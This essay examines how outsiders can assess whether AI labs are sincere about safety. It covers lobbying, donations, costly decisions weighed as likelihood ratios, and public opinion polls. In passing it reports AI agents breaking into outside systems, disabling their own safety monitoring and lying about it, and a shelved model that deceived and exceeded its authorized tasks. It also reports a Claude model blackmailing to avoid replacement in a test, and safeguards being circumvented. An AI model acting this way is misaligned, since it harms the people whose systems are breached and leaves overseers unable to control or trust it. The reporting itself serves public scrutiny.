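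Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for it. That question was fair, because a competitor that secretly paid for a supposedly independent campaign would have a serious conflict of interest. But OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's money and instructions. By also asking for communications about a state bill, it gave people reason to think it was trying to burden or intimidate its opponents. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

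OpenAI did not publicly produce evidence that Musk had funded or directed Encode or the Midas Project, and both groups denied it. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but he did so openly, before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's subpoenas show only what it suspected. Nonprofits could make such suspicions easier to answer by publishing the names of their large donors before any lawsuit.

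### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent money on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and federal filings showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

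Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. According to 凤凰网, Amodei describes such funding as part of a defense against a coalition opposed to regulation.

Anthropic's $20 million donation could come from real concern about AI, or it could be an investment in lawmakers who would write rules that suit the company and protect it from a hostile administration. The amount doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic takes in that much in about two and a half hours at its third-quarter pace. If 60% of sincere labs and 40% of insincere ones would make such a donation, it should raise even odds that a lab is sincere only to 3 to 2. Donations to Leading the Future are just as ambiguous. Brockman may honestly believe that a patchwork of state laws would hold back a beneficial technology, but he also owns part of a company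 that those laws would regulate.

Outsiders can learn more from which candidates the money supports. In February TechCrunch reported that a group tied to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him. In October Bores publicly criticized Anthropic's draft bill, so the support had not secured his loyalty to the company. A donor who keeps supporting candidates after they ask for stricter rules than the donor wants gives outsiders better evidence of its motives than one who supports only allies.

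Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to name theirs. The public knows about Anthropic's donation because Anthropic announced it. Public First Action campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, and it would be more credible if it named its other large donors too.

### Advocacy nonprofits

Many nonprofits that lobby for AI safety get money from Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic. Erickson infers that the company's owners are financing the movement to regulate it. He cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Coxon had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. The first three accounts to promote his announcement belonged to people who run groups funded through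 Tallinn's network, and the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before he posted.

These details suggest that Coxon or his allies planned the publicity, as advocacy groups often do, but they don't show that Anthropic's investors planned it or that it helped the company. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares when a departing researcher told the public that its industry was reckless.

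The reaction to the leaked bill is better evidence about whether shared donors control the movement. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that other safety advocates also thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim's article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. If the donors had wanted these groups to protect Anthropic, October 2026 would have been an important time for the groups to do so. The criticism doesn't rule out subtler influence, because donors can still decide which kinds of regulation have well-funded advocates.

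Besides lobbying, some nonprofits place staff in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that a billionaire's funding allowed people who shared his concerns about AI to help write the rules. Horizon replied that it promoted no particular policy agenda and that funders did not help decide where fellows worked.

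Lawmakers have reason to accept such help because few congressional offices can afford technical experts. AI companies have paid for fellows too. Two months later Politico reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others were supporting a separate program that placed AI experts in Senate offices. A fellow can give honest advice under either arrangement, but she may hesitate to oppose the people who pay her salary or might later hire her.

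Congressional offices could publish each fellow's funding and keep fellows off bills that would directly affect their funders' investments. Researchers could check whether offices with Horizon fellows changed their positions on AI bills more than similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one. A large difference would suggest that the placements influenced policy, though it wouldn't show whether the fellows had served their funders or taught the offices something about AI.

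## Costly decisions and track records

Anthropic supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and a year later it circulated a federal bill that would have overridden it. Someone who knows about only one of those decisions will misjudge the company. Weighing the whole record is safer but takes some discipline, because anyone can make a large organization look good or bad by choosing which decisions to cite.

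### How to weigh a record

A fair assessment starts with a written rule for which decisions count, set before anyone checks whether those decisions reflect well on the organization. For a lab, the rule might cover every major model release, change to the safety policy, bill it lobbied on, serious incident and departure of a senior safety researcher in the past two years. The rule should include decisions that the lab would leave out. Critics' lists help to find these because, although they are as selective as a press release, they leave out different things. For example, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people and of lobbying to weaken regulation.

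The assessor then estimates what each decision cost the organization, compared with what a purely commercial company would have done, and writes down the best self-interested explanation for the decision. The estimate uses the cost the organization expected at the time, since it couldn't have known how things would turn out. Finally, the assessor gives the decision a rough likelihood ratio. In the examples below, a sincere lab is one that would give up a lot of profit to make AI safer.

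Which decisions an evaluator counts can affect the conclusion more than how each one is scored. Suppose a defender picks nine decisions that each double the odds that an organization is sincere, and a critic picks nine that each halve them. Starting from even odds, the defender's list gives odds of 512 to 1 in favor of sincerity, the critic's gives 512 to 1 against, and the two lists combined leave the odds even.

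### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode and Dario Amodei each produced such a list in October 2026, after the leak of Anthropic's draft bill. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gives Calvin's nine items:

1. Anthropic has its own team designing custom chips.
2. It has signed deals for $500 billion of computing.
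3. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.
4. Anthropic spends enormous amounts of computing on speeding up AI research.
5. It dropped its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy.
6. It was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules on models used only inside the company.
7. It told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals.
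8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
9. It gave Congress the draft bill.

Amodei replied at length and politely. He said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost daily. He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the fifth and sixth as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the letter, the comment and the bill, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better.

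The point about timing is mostly right. SiliconANGLE published *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) on August 5, about five weeks before Amodei's September essay. But Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving Claude's users. Downing puts the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion, so Calvin's figure was too low.

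Amodei also offered his own list of decisions from the past year, which he said were costly to Anthropic and "far outweigh" Calvin's. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. These are the likeliest suggestions:

| What Amodei cites | What a cynic would say |
|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 | Anthropic already did most of what the law requires |
| Very strict safeguards against biological weapons | An attack planned with Claude could ruin the company |
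| Delaying Mythos | The delay was good publicity |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay proposing regulation | It gave Anthropic influence over rules for its rivals |
| The clash with the Department of War | It pleased staff and customers |
| Support for export controls on chips | They hold back Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | It won favor in Washington |
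| Long risk reports and model documentation | Large customers and regulators want them |
| 5% of its stock for a public benefit fund | It bought goodwill before the share sale |

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other considerations, not always visible to the public, forced the company to make several of them.

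Outsiders can see some of the opposition Amodei has faced. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia publicly attacked him after he backed export controls on the chips it sells. His warnings have also annoyed politicians. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a Republican senator's complaint, made shortly before the share sale, about his "alarmist approach".

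Calvin and Amodei disagree more about what to compare Anthropic with than about the facts. Amodei's list makes Anthropic look good compared with an ordinary technology company, while Calvin's makes it look bad compared with a company that acts as if its own warnings were true. Both comparisons can be accurate. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

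The first four items on Calvin's list are therefore weak evidence about motive, even though they may matter most for everyone's safety. Both a sincere believer in Amodei's "race to the top" and a cynic would buy the computing power. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a writer who thinks the company sincerely believes that nobody else is worried enough about superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". If so, Anthropic could pass every test of sincerity and still judge its own releases too generously.

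### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. According to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a description for a model it wasn't selling.

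The main cost was lost sales. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Amodei's figure of four months would fit if he counted from when the model was ready. Nine weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $11.8 billion. If selling Mythos would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost about $1.2 billion, and probably less because Anthropic was smaller in the spring. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it sells computing for more than it pays.

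Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who instead see Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing". Calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable, and customers could buy a version of it two months later. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, in which case it gave up very little by delaying the release.

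If the warning had been only marketing, Mythos would probably have been an ordinary model. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Willison, an independent developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Masnick (2026), who writes for Techdirt, places the announcement between hype and appropriate caution, and has heard from people in the industry that the tool is good but "not magical".

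Masnick also reports that, days after the public release, someone got around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon told the government. The Trump administration then put export controls on the new models, which led Anthropic to shut off access to them. This suggests that the danger wasn't invented. But it also shows that a purely commercial lab would also have had good reason to be careful, since a hasty release could lead the government to take the product off the market. I put the likelihood ratio for the Mythos delay at about 1.5.

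### The dispute with the Department of War

By January 2026, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, and had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. That month, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The later events come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. Within eight days, the department had declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered it removed within 180 days.

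Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the designations illegal. Huamani (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

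The court rulings are weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, because a company can win or lose in court whether it refused for good reasons or for publicity. What Anthropic expected to lose by refusing is better evidence.

The contract was small, worth about 26 hours of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The designation could have cost much more, because it kept defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the designation would probably hurt revenue and put off investors. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Anthropic's later growth suggests that the judges were right, though nobody could be sure of that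 in February.

Refusing also had benefits. Many of Anthropic's engineers joined because of its principles, and some would have left if it had given in. Customers who distrust the administration may have liked the company more. But some of its investors complained that Amodei wouldn't take advice from experienced technology executives even about the Pentagon, according to a report by The Information that 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translated. Their complaint suggests they didn't think the refusal was good for business.

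To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose 80% of sincere labs would refuse. The other 20% might think they could do more good by continuing to work with the Pentagon. An insincere lab refuses only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Its expected loss is the $0.2 billion contract plus $3 billion multiplied by the probability of severe retaliation. Its expected gain, from staff and customers, could be anything from zero to $2 billion, with every amount equally likely.

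With a 40% chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.4 × 3 = $1.4 billion. The gain exceeds that amount 30% of the time, so 30% of insincere labs refuse and the ratio is 80/30, or 2.7. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Expected chance of retaliation | Largest possible gain | Insincere labs that refuse | Likelihood ratio | Belief rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | 75% | 1.1 | 52% |
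| 40% | $2 billion | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 50% | $2 billion | 15% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 40% | $4 billion | 65% | 1.2 | 55% |

These amounts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence in its record about its motives if it expected to be punished, but it is almost no evidence if Anthropic thought the Pentagon was bluffing. Messages or board minutes from those two days in February would therefore be more useful than another court ruling.

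Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of what a competitor would do. But OpenAI is only one competitor, and it faced a different choice because it already knew what had happened to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also made a costly decision in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

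A company with only commercial motives would also have had strong reasons to delay. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government system that summer. Another incident could have damaged OpenAI's planned share offering. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was also short.

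Shelving the model is therefore weaker evidence of motive than it first appears, with a ratio of perhaps 1.3. It is better evidence of competence, since it shows that OpenAI's tests could find a serious problem and that managers would act on the result. OpenAI could strengthen this evidence by publishing both models' scores on the same alignment tests, so that readers could see whether GPT-6.2 met the standard GPT-6.1 had failed or whether the standard had changed.

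A lab would provide stronger evidence of its motives by shelving a model that worked well for customers but tried to influence its successor's training.

### The public benefit fund

The pledge of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund is the most expensive item on Amodei's list. At the offering valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stock is worth $75 billion. Shareholders pay for it because each then owns a smaller part of the company. If existing shareholders bear the whole cost in proportion to their holdings, an investor with a $10 billion stake gives up $500 million. A typical co-founder, who plans to keep about $4 billion after giving away the rest, gives up about $200 million of that.

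The size of Anthropic's $75 billion gift is evidence against a purely self-interested motive, because a company that only wanted goodwill could have bought plenty of it for a tenth as much. Anthropic did have self-interested reasons to give. It was about to ask the public for money at a time when many people resented AI companies' wealth, and a large gift might improve its reputation and make heavy taxes on AI profits less likely.

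The gift is good evidence of generosity but poor evidence about safety, because a company could donate 5% of its stock and still release models recklessly. I would give it a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 on whether Anthropic would sacrifice profit to make AI safer.

The fund's terms affect that number. Outsiders should check who votes the shares, who chooses the grants and how soon the fund can sell. A fund that had to hold its shares for years would have the same kind of conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation.

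### Bad news as evidence

A lab's reports of its own failures can be better evidence of candor than its sacrifices, depending on who disclosed what, how soon and under what pressure.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. That admission counts in its favor, since a company managing its image would usually have offered an explanation.

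By then, however, OpenAI was under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and California's reporting rules. A company that expects investigators to find an incident loses little by disclosing it first.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach looks worse. Information Age's November report, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, says that one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal couldn't repair the weakness or check whether anyone else had used it. Telling the government promptly would have caused OpenAI some embarrassment but revealed no trade secrets.

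OpenAI might have discovered the breach only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face incident in July, which would excuse some of the delay. Any lab could prevent this kind of doubt by publishing when each incident happened, when the lab found out, and when it told the people affected.

Incidents that outsiders discover on their own are a better basis for comparing labs than the number each lab publishes, because a simple count rewards labs that hide incidents. Suppose a lab has published 19 incidents, and victims and journalists find ten on their own, eight of which were already on the lab's list. The lab is then publishing about 80% of its incidents, and the true total is around 24 (19 ÷ 0.8). If only one of the ten was on the list, the rate is 10% and the total is nearer 190. This method overestimates the rate for a lab that publishes mainly what outsiders would have found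 anyway, but it still gives the lab a reason to publish more.

Some bad news also helps the organization that reports it. In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude model in a fictional company resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying that the purpose was to have something to tell policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The experiment may be sound, but publishing it helped Anthropic argue for regulation, so publication is weak evidence that the company is willing to embarrass itself.

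Anthropic's letter to Congress is a better test because it concerned real intrusions into other people's systems. The company chose the explanation that was better for its product, a misconfigured test, which an engineer can fix quickly, over misaligned goals, which might make the model unsafe to sell. Anthropic later walked the statement back, which is to its credit, more so if its own staff noticed the problem before critics did. But it had still sent Congress an account that erred in the company's favor.

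Multiplying the ratios combines these judgments. The Mythos delay, the Pentagon refusal and the fund have ratios of 1.5, 2.7 and 1.2, for a product of about 4.9. If the letter and the draft bill each have a ratio of 0.6, the product falls to about 1.7, and belief in Anthropic's sincerity rises from 50% to 64%. A skeptic who accepts both 0.6 ratios but gives the three favorable decisions 1.1, 1.1 and 1 ends up at 30%. Two careful people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the record should raise or lower their trust. Comparing their ratios shows them where they disagree, which here is mostly over the Pentagon refusal, rated 2.7 by one and 1.1 by the other.

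### What insiders know

Employees see much of what outsiders have to guess at, and some have risked money to stay free to talk about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

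Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms on a smaller scale. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this publicly in mid-2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that some severance agreements had included such clauses and that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

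Contract clauses that discourage former staff from speaking out hide individual complaints and make other former employees' silence weaker evidence that a lab has no serious hidden problem. Suppose each researcher who leaves a lab with such a problem has a 30% chance of speaking out, compared with 5% at a lab without one. If five people leave and all stay quiet, the odds of a hidden problem fall by 78%, because (0.70 ÷ 0.95)⁵ is about 0.22. If a contract lowers those chances to 3% and 1%, the odds fall by only about 10%. A lab without a serious hidden problem therefore has good reason to release former staff from these clauses and to say so in public.

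People also resign for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, and some who leave with a warning then start a competing company or a nonprofit that needs attention. A warning is more useful when it makes a specific claim than when it expresses general alarm. Jan Leike's complaint that his team was short of computing power could be checked against OpenAI's records. Jacob Coxon's statement that the industry was gambling with people's lives showed that he was worried, but outsiders had no way to check whether he was right.

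On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

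Most of these employees probably own shares, so calling the next product unsafe goes against their financial interest. But such warnings can also work as advertising, and readers can't tell how many people "many" is. The report gained support less than a week later, when Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. If an outside group surveyed staff anonymously every six months and published the results with the response rate, the public would have a firmer number and could see whether the doubts were growing.

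### What a nonprofit's record looks like

A safety nonprofit has no product to hold back, but it can make other costly decisions, such as publishing findings that hurt its friends, correcting its own mistakes in public, and refusing money.

Criticism is the strongest evidence of independence when its subject can retaliate. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports meets this condition, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to do further reviews. If a nonprofit takes donations from Anthropic's staff and criticizes only OpenAI, its criticism doesn't show that it is independent, even if it is always correct. An outsider should again list the decisions to examine in advance, covering everything the nonprofit published about its donors' companies in a given period and any evaluations it started but never released.

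Public corrections take little effort to make but are surprisingly rare. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, has kept a page of its own mistakes for years. One entry describes how he and his co-founder promoted GiveWell on websites in 2007 without properly saying who they were. Few organizations would volunteer that about their founders, although the incident was already public when GiveWell described it. An AI evaluator's corrections page should list who found each error and whom it favored. Readers would learn something they could not learn from a statement of values if outsiders had found nearly all the errors, or if nearly all the errors had favored one lab.

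Refused donations are harder for outsiders to see, because nobody publishes them. A nonprofit could keep a public register of the gifts it turned down, giving the amount, the donor's industry and the reason, without naming anyone. The size of the sacrifice depends on how badly the group needed the money. After its recent fundraising, METR could turn down $2 million from a lab employee with little effect, but a group with only enough money for three months of salaries would risk closing if it refused the same gift.

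## What changes outsiders' trust: polls and experiments

Most people form an impression of an organization from using a chatbot, seeing headlines and talking to friends, rather than by weighing its decisions one by one. Pollsters can measure that impression even when nobody knows exactly where it came from.

Among pollsters, Verasight has come closest to asking about stated motives, in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). On June 18 and 19, it told 1,690 American adults that AI companies had proposed rules for their own industry, and asked them why the companies had done so. Only 9% thought the companies were mainly trying to protect the public, which is the companies' own explanation. Another 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies by favoring established players and blocking competition, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure.

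### Trust in AI companies as a group

In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Eight percent had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. In August 2024 the figures were 8%, 24% and 59%.

In those 18 months, California passed SB 53, OpenAI restructured under conditions set by two attorneys general, and Anthropic applied its stricter security standard for the first time. Most people either didn't hear about these events or weren't persuaded by them, or bad news canceled out the effect. The survey ended on February 23, the day before Anthropic took its promise to pause out of its policy, so it can't show how people reacted.

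Anthropic's own poll found similar distrust. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is awkward for Anthropic but supports its case for mandatory outside testing.

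By September 2026, 73% of American adults were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

The percentages depend heavily on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

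Low agreement with a favorable statement can also overstate distrust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 Morning Consult poll of 1,048 American adults, in which only 13% agreed that AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". But only 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. At least 54% therefore agreed with neither statement, and many of them probably have no firm opinion.

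### Differences between companies

Morning Consult also asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. These are its American results for March and April 2026, with the last column calculated from the others:

| | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
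| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Among people with an opinion, Anthropic rates higher than OpenAI but lower than two products from companies whose branding emphasizes safety much less. The comparison is rough because different people have opinions about each brand. If the quarter of Americans who have a view of Anthropic are richer and better educated than average, they would probably trust any AI company more than other Americans would.

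In Morning Consult's polls, Anthropic's net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) rose by 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026. In that year Anthropic made the most publicized decisions in its history: it refused the Pentagon's terms, dropped its promise to pause and limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations. These decisions had no clear effect on the general public's trust. Chance alone could produce a change of about 2 points, even if Morning Consult had surveyed 5,000 people in each of the two months.

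Anthropic has a much bigger lead over OpenAI in a ranking of corporate reputations. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which Axios (2026) published in May, Anthropic ranked 15th among the most visible brands in America and OpenAI ranked 68th. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic within a point of each other, while OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans. But reputation covers more than motives, since people also admire companies for good products and fast growth.

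In an American poll that Euronews (2026) reported in August, around 75% of respondents said they did not trust Dario Amodei, and about as many said the same of Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Some of that is probably unfamiliarity, since a person who has never heard of Amodei can truthfully say she doesn't trust him.

### Who people want to do the testing

Americans prefer independent testing of AI systems to testing by the companies themselves. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could name more than one tester. In 2023 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a poll in nine countries, and support for testing by independent experts ranged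 from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

In Verasight's June survey, 89% of Americans supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment. That figure probably overstates how much people care, because the question mentioned no cost or delay and offered no neutral answer.

An experiment that made people choose between competing aims found a weaker preference for outside control. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put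 innovation first. Putting the government in charge instead of firms increased a proposal's chances by only about a quarter as much. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred the government, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. The experiment didn't offer independent evaluators as an option.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology firms supported regulation about as much as people who didn't. A lab that wins the public's trust should therefore not expect the public to let it regulate itself.

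Whether people trust AI companies more than the government depends on what they are trusting them to do. Morning Consult found that people trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. But 49% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, while 15% wanted the companies to have it. When Verasight asked specifically about Anthropic, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they didn't know enough to answer.

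### Experiments on AI companies

To find out what changes trust, researchers have to tell randomly assigned groups of people different things about a company and compare their reactions. Few researchers have done this with AI companies, and most of them used fictional ones.

In the most relevant study, a survey experiment on AI audits with 3,002 people, participants rewarded firms for having audits and valued outside audits more than internal ones. The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

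In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho varied short descriptions of AI companies. Explaining the technology clearly and asking the public for feedback raised trust the most. Following national or international standards also helped. Technical performance and data quality mattered less, apparently because people assumed the product worked well enough for them. A company with mediocre engineering could therefore win trust by communicating well.

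Other experiments tested trust in a product. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested structured warnings about the risks of using AI for health information in an experiment with 500 participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 2.73 among those who saw a warning and 3.13 among those who didn't. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the people who saw no warning trusted the AI more than a typical person who saw one. But the warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on the AI.

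Warnings may also make people less willing to leave safety to the companies. Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman combined survey data from nine countries with a Facebook ad experiment and found that concern about AI increased customers' preference for government regulation over self-regulation by firms. A lab that frightens people about AI may therefore increase support for regulation without becoming more trusted.

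No published experiment seems to have told people about a real lab's safety pledges, its board or its warnings of catastrophe and then measured whether they trusted its motives more. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving one group a neutral description of Anthropic and another the same description plus an account of the Pentagon dispute, then asking both groups Verasight's question about motives. With about 640 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to 14% in the share who think the company mainly wants to protect the public.

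### Assurance, sacrifice and arguing against interest

No one has run that experiment yet, so the best evidence comes from other fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites studies showing that outside assurance makes corporate reports more credible. In *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009), for example, Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart found that readers considered a company's environmental and social information more reliable when an outside firm had checked it. The experiments show that people value a check, but because readers of such a report mostly see the assurer's name and conclusion, they don't show whether people can tell a thorough check from a superficial one.

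People are also more persuasive when they follow their own advice. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd et al., 2018) studied a campaign to install solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteer organizers who had themselves installed panels through the program recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't.

The organizers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may simply have been keener and worked harder. To test this, the researchers ran online experiments with 1,805 people. Participants were more willing to install panels when the organizer had done so, largely because they took it as a sign that the organizer really believed in solar power. A safety nonprofit's director who wants AI development to slow down could send a similar signal by selling her AI shares.

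*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to save energy. The quality of the researcher's science was the same in every version. When the researcher reportedly used a lot of energy at home or flew often, participants found the advice much less credible and were less willing to follow it, even if they already thought climate change was important.

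AI safety organizations face the same problem when their leaders warn about a technology they are building or investing in. The warning could be correct whatever the leaders do, but it will probably persuade fewer people if their behavior doesn't match it.

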